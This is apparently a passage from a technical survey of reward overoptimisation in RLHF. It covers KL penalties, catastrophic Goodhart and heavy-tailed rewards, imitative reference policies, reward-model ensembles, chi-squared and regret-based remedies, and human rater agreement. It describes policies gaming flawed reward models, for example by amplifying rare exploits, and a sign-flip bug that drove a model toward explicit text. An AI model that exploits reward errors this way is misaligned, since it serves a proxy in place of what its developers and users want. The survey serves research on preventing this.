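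With verifiable rewards, the penalty can preserve bad behaviour. π\* keeps accepted responses in their original proportions, so exploits that pass the check keep their share of those responses. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a case in which training had made exploits rarer than in the starting model. Raising β to 0.3 removed that benefit and lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%. The penalty helps in such cases only when the starting model's mixture of accepted answers is better than the one training would reach without it.

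### Rare responses with enormous scores

A penalty per nat protects against reward errors only if exploiting a large error takes many nats. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when that is so. They write the proxy reward $U$ as the true value $V$ plus an error $X$:

$$U = V + X$$

Suppose one response in a million exploits a flaw in the reward model and gets a proxy reward of 10⁸. Raising its probability to one in a thousand produces a divergence of only 0.006 nats and adds about 100,000 to the expected proxy reward. Even at β = 2, the penalty would be 0.012. The other 99.9% of responses are the same as before, so the average true value hardly changes. If proxy rewards had followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same 0.006 nats could have raised the expected proxy reward by at most 0.11.

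The difference lies in the tails. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. The table shows the KL divergence that results from raising the probability of a reward above $t$ to $1/t$. In every case, this change adds between about 1 and 1.5 to the expected reward.

| Threshold $t$ | Heavy tail: probability $t^{-3}$ | Exponential tail: probability $e^{-t}$ | Bell curve |
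|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 nats | 0.67 nats | 5.0 nats |
| 100 | 0.082 nats | 0.94 nats | 50 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.0017 nats | 1.0 nats | 5,000 nats |

When the proxy reward has a heavy tail, exploiting more extreme rewards takes less KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies achieve arbitrarily high expected proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the true value is light-tailed, those policies are no better than the reference policy in the limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the theorem predicts a lack of improvement, not a collapse. For light-tailed rewards, they prove that a small divergence allows only a small gain.

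Heavy tails also break the formula for the optimal policy. The sum $Z$ becomes infinite at every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum for training to approach. (A real model has a finite number of possible responses, so its rewards can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but they can behave that way over the range that matters.)

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. PPO learns from responses it has sampled, and a one-in-a-million response would have had roughly a 23% chance of appearing at least once in InstructGPT's 256,000 episodes. Kwa and colleagues expect reward and divergence would usually grow together in practice. They think a cap on divergence, or a controller like the one Ziegler and colleagues used to hold it at a target, is more dangerous. Once the divergence is fixed, the policy can get more reward by making rare exploits more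 extreme, and it can free up divergence for this by giving up some ordinary quality.

Experiments on two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, tested whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly followed a bell curve, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. There was also a direct search for token sequences with high rewards. A policy that used the best sequence found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.4 nats from the chat model and would gain less than 0.03 points of average reward. If rewards followed a bell curve, a policy with that divergence could raise its average reward by about five standard deviations.

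This is reassuring about those two models but not about rewards in general. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and a stronger optimiser might find what it missed. Some other rewards, such as a trading agent's profits, are known to have heavy tails. Capping the reward removes the problem in the theorem, but a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid very large losses.

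### When the error depends on quality

Light tails are enough for a good outcome only if the error is also independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case, if the true value has no upper limit, lowering β raises it without limit. The formula for π\* makes the reason visible. It multiplies each response's probability by

$$e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta} \times e^{X/\beta}$$

When the true value $V$ and the error $X$ are independent, the policy's weighting splits into a separate factor for each, so $V$ ends up with exactly the distribution that a perfect reward model would have given it at the same β. The error only adds KL divergence that doesn't improve the true value. If both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, then at β = 1 the mean of each rises by 1. The policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is 1 nat, half of which comes from raising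 the error.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent of true value. In the earlier three-response example, the harmful response had the lowest true value and by far the largest error. All the errors were small and bounded, so no tail was heavy, yet the true value still turned negative at β = 0.5.

Even a reward model that is right on average at every level of quality can mislead. Kwa and colleagues describe one where true values follow a standard bell curve and the reward model scores very good and very bad responses perfectly. For responses with true values between −1 and 1, its errors average zero but have a standard deviation of 2. The highest proxy scores then go mainly to mediocre responses with lucky errors. Responses that score above 1 have an average true value of 0.74, but those that score above 3 average only 0.34. With ever higher thresholds the average tends to 1, whereas independent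 light-tailed error would let it grow without limit. (The paper gives this limit as 0, but lucky errors need to be slightly smaller for responses near the top of the mediocre range, which makes it 1.)

Kwa and colleagues think the decline in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured comes from dependence between a reward model's error and the true value, since the reward models they tested had light tails. Such dependence could arise if responses that exploit a reward model's errors tend to have features that people dislike. Kwa and colleagues also allow that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors. Independent error, whether light-tailed or heavy-tailed, could cancel the gain from optimisation but couldn't take the average true value below where it started, so a policy that ends up worse than its reference policy is evidence of dependence.

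### Small divergences and large changes

KL divergence measures how improbable the policy's new behaviour was under the reference policy, which is a poor guide to how much the behaviour matters. If training raised the probability of a response containing dangerous medical advice from one in a million to one in a thousand, a service answering a million requests a day would give that response about a thousand times a day instead of once. The divergence could be as low as 0.006 nats.

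Gao and colleagues point out that small, well-targeted changes to a policy can alter its behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence. For example, an agent's decision whether to delete a user's files may depend on one token. Raising the probability of "yes" from 1% to 99% produces a divergence of 4.5 nats. Rewording a 300-token answer without changing its content, at an average of 0.1 nats per token, produces 30 nats. Any KL limit that allows the rewording would therefore also allow the change in the agent's decision.

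Averaging over prompts hides changes too. Suppose a policy matches the reference policy on 999 prompts out of 1,000, but on the remaining one always gives a response that the reference policy would give one time in a million. The divergence on that prompt is 13.8 nats, but the average on the developer's training chart is 0.014.

### An imitator as the reference policy

The penalty also relies on the reference policy to represent acceptable behaviour. That policy is usually a network trained to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that keeping a capable agent close to such a network only weakly constrains it, even if the people the network imitates are entirely trustworthy.

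Part of the problem is the direction in which imitation training measures error. Training makes the divergence of people from the imitator small, so the imitator gives a reasonable probability to whatever people do, but it can still do things people never do. Suppose people never take some action and the imitator takes it one time in a thousand. The divergence of people from the imitator is only 0.001 nats. A policy that copies the imitator incurs no KL penalty, yet its divergence from people is infinite.

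A careful imitator has to leave gaps like this because its data rule out little in an unfamiliar situation. Cohen and colleagues formalise this using Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. For any program that describes how people behave, a slightly longer one behaves identically until some event that has never happened before and from then on maximises reward, so no data from before the event can distinguish the two. If the longer program needs 20 extra bits, the imitator gives it about a millionth of the shorter program's weight. A policy can switch to the longer program's behaviour with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats over the agent's whole lifetime, however long it goes on maximising reward.

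More training data hardly helps. It rules out simple events as triggers because they have already happened, but as the data grows, the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur increases extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model without any preference training. The policy wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral, which was also the reference policy, wrote the student's. The reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies. A fixed KL penalty was hard to tune because it became too small to matter once the policy found a sufficiently rewarding strategy, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the policy from learning anything. They therefore designed a policy whose total KL divergence was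 capped over a 256-token episode.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few replies, because Mixtral itself predicted more silence once the pattern was established in the transcript. With 10 nats, the policy used the same strategy only part of the time. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's teaching in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat policy and in 85% with the 10-nat policy.

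With a KL budget of 10 nats, a policy can make a behaviour that occurs once in 22,000 conversations occur in every one. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in the training data fall silent the way the policy did even once in 22,000 conversations, so the policy probably diverged more from real people than from the model imitating them. When they lengthened the conversation but kept the same total budget, silence was at least as common, even though the divergence per token was lower. They conclude that developers should monitor the total KL divergence instead of the divergence per token.

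The experiment supports the claim that simple, inhuman behaviour can have a small KL divergence from an imitator, but it doesn't test the full theorem. Silence was simple, but not because it was the best way to earn reward, so the link between high reward and simplicity is still unconfirmed, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem also assumes Solomonoff induction, which no real network performs. The KL budgets were not unusually large. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, every method reached its best gold reward at between 27 and 45 nats, on responses of at most 128 tokens.

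Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL constraint but changing the imitator used as the reference policy. A policy at a finite KL divergence from the reference policy can't do anything the reference policy never does, which some other measures of distance don't guarantee. The proposed imitator is pessimistic, giving each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the people being imitated gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks a person for help. If the correct model is among the plausible ones, a policy is at least as close to those people as it is to this imitator. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for a language model.

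### Fluent and maximally bad

An accident at OpenAI shows what an imitative reference policy does preserve. Ziegler and colleagues were training a model to continue stories in a positive tone when a change to their code reversed the sign of the reward. On its own, this kind of mistake usually produces incoherent text. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the result was a model that sought low ratings while still staying close to natural language. In effect, training maximised

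$$-r(y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The instructions told raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings. The model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the story's opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and found out after it had finished. Ziegler and colleagues describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output", and suggest giving every rater a way to halt training, like the cord that workers can pull on a Toyota production line.

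"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" also reports a run with the correct reward and no penalty, which produced strings of cheerful words such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The model trained with the penalty wrote fluently but pursued the opposite goal. The reference policy had learned from web text and novels, which include explicit scenes, so the model could write fluent explicit text with little KL divergence from it. The penalty kept the output similar to what a person might have written, which includes much that a developer would not want.

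### A smaller region with the same objective

Wang and colleagues object to the penalty because, if the proxy reward is wrong, maximising it over a smaller region around the reference policy still maximises the wrong thing. They prefer to correct the reward itself, and call KL control a "last-resort hedge", which limits the damage a faulty reward can do but doesn't fix it.

The penalty's defenders can accept nearly all of this, since the designers of RLHF introduced it partly to keep the policy where the reward model was still valid. An inequality in the same paper shows what that restraint is worth. Write $h$ for the size of the reward model's error on a response. For any positive number λ,

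$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h] \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{\lambda h}\right]\right)$$

The left side is the average size of the error on the policy's own responses, which nobody can measure directly. The right side depends on the divergence and on how large the errors are under the reference policy. If those errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, their average size under the reference policy is 0.8. With the best λ for each divergence, the inequality limits the average size under the trained policy to at most 1.5 at half a nat, 2.3 at 2 nats and 4.2 at 8 nats. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the last term is infinite and the inequality gives no finite limit, which is the catastrophic Goodhart result again.

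The KL penalty limits how wrong the reward model can be on average, provided that extreme errors are rare enough under the reference policy. But it can't ensure that the policy improves, because the bound on the error and the largest possible gain in reward both grow with the square root of the divergence, at about the same rate.

Wang and colleagues' results also support keeping some limit on how far the policy moves from the reference policy. Training on their corrected reward produced the highest gold reward in the benchmark, 1.43 against 1.27 for the best uncorrected method, but they report that all the methods can deteriorate once the policy drifts too far. Their method still measures the KL divergence from the reference policy, and uses it to estimate how unreliable the reward model is as training goes on.

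## Other ways to limit overoptimisation

Researchers have tried to limit overoptimisation with information that the KL penalty leaves out, such as whether several reward models agree about a response and whether the response resembles any that raters have compared. They have used this information to change the score, the measure of distance or the data.

### Combining several reward models

If reward models trained on the same ratings give a response very different scores, at least some of them must be wrong. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on identical comparisons. Only the random seed differed, which changed the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. They tried three ways of combining the five scores, which the invented scores below illustrate:

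| | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a sound answer | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| B: a bad answer that one model overrates | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C: a bad answer that every model overrates | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The mean ranks B above A, and the other two rules correct this. All three rank C first.

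Coste and colleagues copied the set-up of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement between raters. They used best-of-n to optimise against reward models of 44 million parameters, up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. The ensembles' final gold reward was about 30% higher than a single model's with clean labels and about 75% higher with noisy ones. The gold reward never declined when they optimised the ensemble's lowest score or used the variance rule, but with noisy labels it did decline when they optimised the mean.

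Overoptimisation was harder to control with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty of β = 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering the gold reward. With a single reward model, preventing it required β = 0.2, which lowered the gold reward considerably. An ensemble therefore works best alongside a KL penalty, which can then be much weaker than with a single reward model.

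### Errors that every member shares

Five reward models built on one pretrained model are not very diverse. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, they gave the highest score to different responses more than half the time.

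Each reward model can add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt, so taking the lowest of five scores would be meaningless without a correction. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

In best-of-n sampling on Reddit summaries, the summaries chosen by ensembles with separate pretraining beat the supervised model's in 90% of comparisons, compared with 87% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85% for single reward models. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same ratings, so it could make the same errors. A prompted language model that had not seen those ratings also favoured the ensembles' results, but its judgements showed more overoptimisation under PPO.

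Some errors remained even when the reward models in an ensemble were pretrained separately. About 8% of the assistant responses in the preference data were lists, compared with roughly 50% of responses after training against an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the post. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble gave higher scores to responses with these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses in the training data, but their members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from that data.

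Averaging five independent errors cuts their variance to a fifth but leaves a shared error unchanged. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that an ensemble with a common bias converges on the policy that is optimal for the biased average reward.

### A penalty on the probability ratio

Under the KL penalty, a policy can make a very rare response a thousand times more common at almost no cost. The chi-squared divergence replaces the average log-ratio with the average of the ratio itself:

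$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] - 1$$

The table compares the two measures when the policy makes one response more probable and scales down all the others equally:

| Change in the response's probability | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 20% | 0.044 | 0.11 |
| From one in a million to one in a thousand | 0.006 | 1.0 |
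| From one in a million to one in a hundred | 0.082 | 100 |
| From one in a million to always | 13.8 | 1,000,000 |

The thousandfold increase in probability is a smaller change than doubling the probability of a common response when measured by KL divergence, because KL depends on the logarithm of the increase, and the logarithm of 1,000 is only 6.9. It is about nine times larger than the doubling when measured by chi-squared divergence, which doesn't take the logarithm.

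The ratio also controls how far a reward model's errors can grow. If $h$ is the size of the error on a response, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h] \le \sqrt{\left(1 + \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right)\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[h^2]}$$

If the root-mean-square error under the reference policy is 0.1 and the chi-squared divergence is 3, the average error on the policy's responses is at most 0.2. The corresponding KL bound fails for heavy-tailed errors, but the chi-squared bound holds whenever the mean-square error under the reference policy is finite, as it is for many heavy-tailed errors.

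The optimal policy changes too. If $c$ is the coefficient of the chi-squared penalty and $\bar r$ is the average reward under the reference policy, then

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = 1 + \frac{r(y) - \bar r}{2c}$$

as long as this gives no response a negative probability. The multiplier grows in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. In the earlier three-response example, where the reward model badly overrates the rare, harmful response C, the best KL penalty gave a true value of about 0.37. With chi-squared and c = 0.16, the useless response A drops to zero, the good response B rises to 0.91 and C to only 0.09, for a true value of 0.81. Like the KL penalty, though, chi-squared would hold back a rare, excellent response just as firmly. As c approaches zero, the policy still ends up always giving C.

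*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) builds this penalty into DPO by replacing each log-ratio in the loss with the ratio plus its logarithm. Including the logarithm amounts to keeping a KL penalty as well. DPO's derivation requires every probability to stay above zero, and the KL penalty ensures this.

They illustrate the benefit with an example in which the reference policy gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. Two other responses, worth 1 and 0, are so rare that a dataset of n comparisons may easily miss them, and the reward model ranks them in the wrong order. At small β, DPO puts too much probability on the worthless response, and at large β it stays too close to the reference policy. With a well-chosen coefficient, the new method falls short of the safe response by an amount that shrinks as 1/√n, far faster than DPO's shortfall does at any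 β.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that their method can perform nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. The proof assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the network can represent the optimal policy. The proven bound on the method's error also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

### Penalising the states an agent reaches

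Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reached the chi-squared penalty from a different starting point. They call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward under the reference policy. With a correlation of ρ, and both gains in standard deviations under that policy,

$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

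In the three-response example, ρ is 0.69. At c = 0.5, the true value rises by 0.17, and the bound guarantees a rise of at least 0.10. To use the bound, a developer must know the correlation with the true reward, but ratings only give the correlation with what raters prefer.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that, for an agent that acts over many steps, the penalty should cover the situations the agent reaches as well as the actions it chooses. They illustrate this with a simulated diabetes patient, where the true reward reflects the patient's health but the proxy puts more weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time than the reference policy takes similar actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. To measure how far the two policies diverge, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish their states and actions, and used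 its output to estimate the ratio of probabilities under the two policies.

True reward, in thousands, was −72.6 for the reference policy and −599 for a policy trained with no penalty. Training with a KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, no better than the reference policy. Penalising both states and actions gave −47.6 with chi-squared and −48.9 with KL, close to the −43.4 from training directly on the true reward. Whether the penalty covered states as well as actions therefore mattered much more here than the choice of divergence. Penalising states alone was less dependable. In a traffic simulation, a chi-squared penalty on states barely improved on the reference policy, while one on actions clearly did.

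In single-turn chat, the policy's response doesn't affect which prompt comes next, so the two kinds of penalty are the same. The language-model experiment therefore compared only the two divergences, chi-squared and KL, with a larger reward model providing the gold reward. The median gold reward over five runs was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL, from a starting point of 16.37, and it fell to 9.16 with no penalty. The gap of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs, 0.27, so this is weak evidence for chi-squared. Laidlaw and colleagues expected state-based penalties to matter once language models worked as agents over many turns, but they didn't test one.

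### Staying within the reward model's data

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* directly estimates where the reward model is accurate, instead of relying on distance from the reference policy. Its reward model keeps the layer that predicts the next token, and is trained both to score responses and to predict the responses in its training data. If the policy chooses a token to which this layer assigns a probability near zero, the method treats the response as unlike the training data.

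The reward model agreed with the gold model on 76% of comparisons when the policy's response contained only familiar tokens, and on 58% when it contained unfamiliar ones, where chance would give 50%. During training, the method assigns the lowest possible value to any unfamiliar token and leaves the values of familiar ones unchanged. An ensemble's variance penalty, by contrast, also lowers the scores of ordinary responses on which its members disagree. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of three sizes, the gold reward kept rising throughout training with this method, while most rival methods, including ensembles of four, eventually overoptimised.

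A response that uses only familiar tokens can still get too high a score from the reward model. The list-formatted answers that Eisenstein and colleagues found would probably pass this test, because some of the training responses were lists too.

### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

Robust optimisation assumes that the reward model's errors may total up to some limit, and picks the policy that does best under the most damaging errors. Wang and colleagues show why the usual version is too cautious. Suppose three responses have proxy rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and the errors may total up to 6. The most damaging error subtracts all 6 points from whichever response the policy gives most often. The policy that does best under this error gives all three responses equally often, including the one that scored 0.

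They propose minimising regret instead, which is the gap between the policy's reward and the reward of the best policy under the same errors. The most damaging error now adds 6 points to a response that the policy rarely gives. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret gives the three responses probabilities of 0.56, 0.39 and 0.06, which hedges against error but still uses the ranking. In training, the method adds a bonus to the scores of sampled responses that have a high proxy reward but a low probability under the policy.

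Wang and colleagues prove that minimising regret does at least as well as the usual version if the proxy reward ranks every response correctly. But overoptimisation comes from errors in the ranking, so the proof is little evidence that minimising regret limits it.

Their nine-method benchmark is also the broadest comparison of these remedies. The table gives the highest gold reward that each method reached, averaged over five runs, with a separate reward model as gold:

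| Method | Peak gold reward |
|---|---|
| Regret, with an error allowance that grows with KL divergence | 1.43 |
| GRPO, no correction | 1.27 |
| PPO, no correction | 1.20 |
| Regret, simpler version with a fixed allowance | 1.17 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 |
| Penalty on unfamiliar tokens | 0.96 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 |
| Reward model with an information-theoretic training objective | 0.87 |
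| Worst-case reward | 0.79 |

Most of the remedies did worse than no remedy, which seems to contradict the papers that introduced them. Part of the reason is that the benchmark used peak reward, which shows how well a method does if the developer stops training at the best moment. Coste and colleagues compared gold rewards at the end of training, after an uncorrected policy had declined. A method that prevents this decline but also limits improvement scores well on final reward but poorly on peak reward. The benchmark also left out the small KL penalty that Coste and colleagues had found ensembles needed under PPO.

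Wang and colleagues used a stronger reward model's scores to set the winning method's error allowance and tune its other settings, which gave it some advantage. In the paper on unfamiliar tokens, the paper's own method also ranked first, ahead of ensembles. The order in the table is weak guidance until someone without a method of their own repeats the comparison on larger models.

### Collecting fresh comparisons

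A more direct remedy is to ask raters about the responses that the policy now gives, and retrain the reward model on their answers. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit. If training covers a distance $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, in $k$ equal rounds with a new reward model for each, the total gold reward is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b \ln \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b \ln d) + b\,d \ln k$$

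Using k rounds therefore adds $b\,d \ln k$ to the gold reward. With the earlier values of a = 0.52 and b = 0.2, the gold reward at the single-round peak is 0.99, and covering the same distance in four rounds would add about 1.4.

The estimate assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The distances roughly add up within a run, but a new reward model may send the policy in a different direction. Keeping $a$ and $b$ constant probably requires a similar amount of new data each round, so four rounds could require four times as many ratings. The formula also can't hold for many rounds, because it is unreliable over very short distances and would eventually predict a larger gain than a perfect reward could give.

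Collecting ratings in rounds may still make better use of them than collecting one large batch. Aouad and colleagues derived the slow growth by assuming that developers choose all the pairs before learning anything about the rewards, and that a rating of one response gives no information about similar responses. Retraining on the policy's latest responses relies on such similarities, because it concentrates new ratings on the kinds of response that raters preferred earlier.

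Ziegler and colleagues tried both approaches in 2019, with people judging the results. For continuing stories in a given style, 5,000 comparisons collected in advance were enough. For summaries, they needed to collect comparisons throughout training to get the best results. Collecting them during training was difficult because the ratings, reward model and policy all depended on one another. By the time they identified a careless rater, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices. They recommended alternating between large batches of ratings and periods of training.

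That human evaluation is unusual. The evidence for ensembles, chi-squared penalties in chat, the unfamiliar-token penalty and regret comes mainly from other reward models and occasionally from prompted language models used as judges. Such tests can show that a method works despite differences between two reward models, but not that people would prefer the result.

None of these methods corrects a mistake that the raters share. Every reward model in an ensemble would learn the mistake, the responses that benefit from it may resemble the reward model's training data, and new comparisons from the same raters would reinforce it.

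## How far human raters agree

In published studies of preference ratings, two people comparing the same pairs of responses disagree on roughly 20% to 40% of them. How serious that is depends on how often they would agree by chance and why they disagree.

### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs of responses:

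| | Second rater picks A | Second rater picks B |
|---|---|---|
| First rater picks A | 40 | 10 |
| First rater picks B | 20 | 30 |

They agree on 70 pairs, or 70%. But two people who never read the responses would also agree fairly often. The first rater picks A half the time and the second picks it 60% of the time. If their choices were unrelated, both would pick A on 30% of pairs and B on 20%, so they would agree on 50%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the distance between chance and perfect agreement that the raters cover:

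$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}} = \frac{0.70 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.40$$

Raters agree by chance less often when they have more options. With two equally popular options, chance agreement is 2 × (1/2)², or 50%, and with four it is 4 × (1/4)², or 25%. Therefore, 60% agreement gives a kappa of 0.20 for choices between two responses and 0.47 for choices among four.

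Chance agreement rises when nearly all the answers are the same. In one check for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark about remembered user preferences, one rater accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of items, but chance agreement was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0. The raters may have been excellent, but one rejection is too few to tell whether they would reject the same bad items. The effect was milder in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), where physicians agreed on 84% of answers, with an average kappa of 0.61. Preference pairs shown in random order avoid this problem because raters choose A and B about equally often. Kappa is then twice the agreement rate minus one.

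Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha does too, and it also handles ordered scales. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variation in numerical scores that comes from real differences between responses.

### Two early studies

Ziegler and colleagues asked hired raters to pick the best of four texts, and two of the researchers judged 100 of the same questions for each task. The two researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time. The paper's main text gives their agreement with the hired raters as 38% for sentiment and 46% for summaries. A more detailed table in the appendix lists those figures as agreement between hired raters, and gives agreement between a researcher and a hired rater as 44% for sentiment and 38% for summaries. The table below uses the appendix figures.

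The closer supervision by Stiennon and colleagues a year later included answering raters' questions in a shared chat room, giving regular feedback and dismissing the weakest performers. Each rater also received 10% to 20% of their questions from a shared pool, so that the researchers could compare their answers. Kappa is in brackets, assuming equally popular options:

| | Sentiment, 2019 (four options) | Summaries, 2019 (four options) | Summaries, 2020 (two options) |
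|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 62% (0.49) | 61% (0.48) | 73% (0.46) |
| A researcher and a rater | 44% (0.25) | 38% (0.17) | 77% (0.54) |
| Two raters | 38% (0.17) | 46% (0.28) | 72% (0.44) |

The researchers' agreement with each other seems to rise from 61% to 73%, but the whole increase comes from having fewer options. Agreement between researchers and raters did improve, from a kappa of 0.17 to 0.54. Closer supervision is the likely reason, although the models and summaries had changed too. (The gap between 77% and 73% is within the margin of error.)

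Agreement also depended on how difficult the comparison was. The researchers in the 2020 study agreed about 80% of the time when one summary came from a supervised model and the other from a person, but only 65% of the time when both came from the same policy after reinforcement learning. Developers who keep collecting ratings on their latest policy can therefore expect agreement to fall, because the responses become more alike.

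### Recent figures

Agreement on general assistant tasks has stayed in much the same range. *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collected four ratings on each of 1,752 pairs. On average, one rater matched the majority of the other three 67% of the time, ranging from 60% on open questions to 74% on reasoning about numerical data. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and all three agreed on 58% of pairs. Fleiss' kappa was 0.43 overall, 0.50 for law and 0.35 for the arts. *TaP* (2025) reports higher agreement, nearly 80% on 300 pairs, but each pair came from two different models, which may have made the choices easier.

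Asking raters more specific questions than which response they prefer doesn't guarantee more agreement. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) had five raters judge how closely each model-written turn matched a professional writer's in content and style, and whether it was a reasonable reply. The average kappa was 0.33, and all five raters agreed on only about a quarter of items.

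Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement either. The physicians' kappa of 0.61 measured agreement on whether answers were correct. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), the median reliability between experts ranged from 0.28 for fluency to 0.53 for empathy. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest figures. Three psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot responses on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. The ICC was between 0.09 and 0.30 for every quality, and the psychiatrists disagreed more on responses about suicide than on those about attention disorders.

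A model that always predicts the more popular choice agrees with a single rater at least as often as another rater does, because it never predicts the minority choice. Agreement between raters can therefore be too low a ceiling for a model trained on their ratings, though developers sometimes treat it as one. The study of research reports calls its 71% agreement a practical upper bound and attributes most of its own model's remaining error to ambiguous pairs. At that level of agreement, the ceiling is between 71% and 83%, depending on whether the disagreement is concentrated on evenly split pairs or spread over all of them. Lyu and colleagues found an automatic method that matched the majority of three raters 69% of the time, slightly more often than a fourth rater did.

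### Carelessness, close calls and different values

Careless raters misread responses or click too quickly. Developers look for carelessness with hidden test questions, and they can end up discarding many judgments. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) discarded 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete responses, failed attention checks and other irregularities.

Averaging removes careless errors if they are independent and equally likely in either direction. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, which is close to what independent errors would produce. If every rater errs at the same rate on every pair, two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so 72% agreement implies an error rate of about 17% (0.83² + 0.17² ≈ 0.72). The majority of three such raters would be wrong only 7.5% of the time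 and would agree with an equally fallible researcher on 78% of pairs. If all the disagreement had instead come from pairs on which raters split evenly, the majority vote would also have been random, and agreement would have stayed at 72%.

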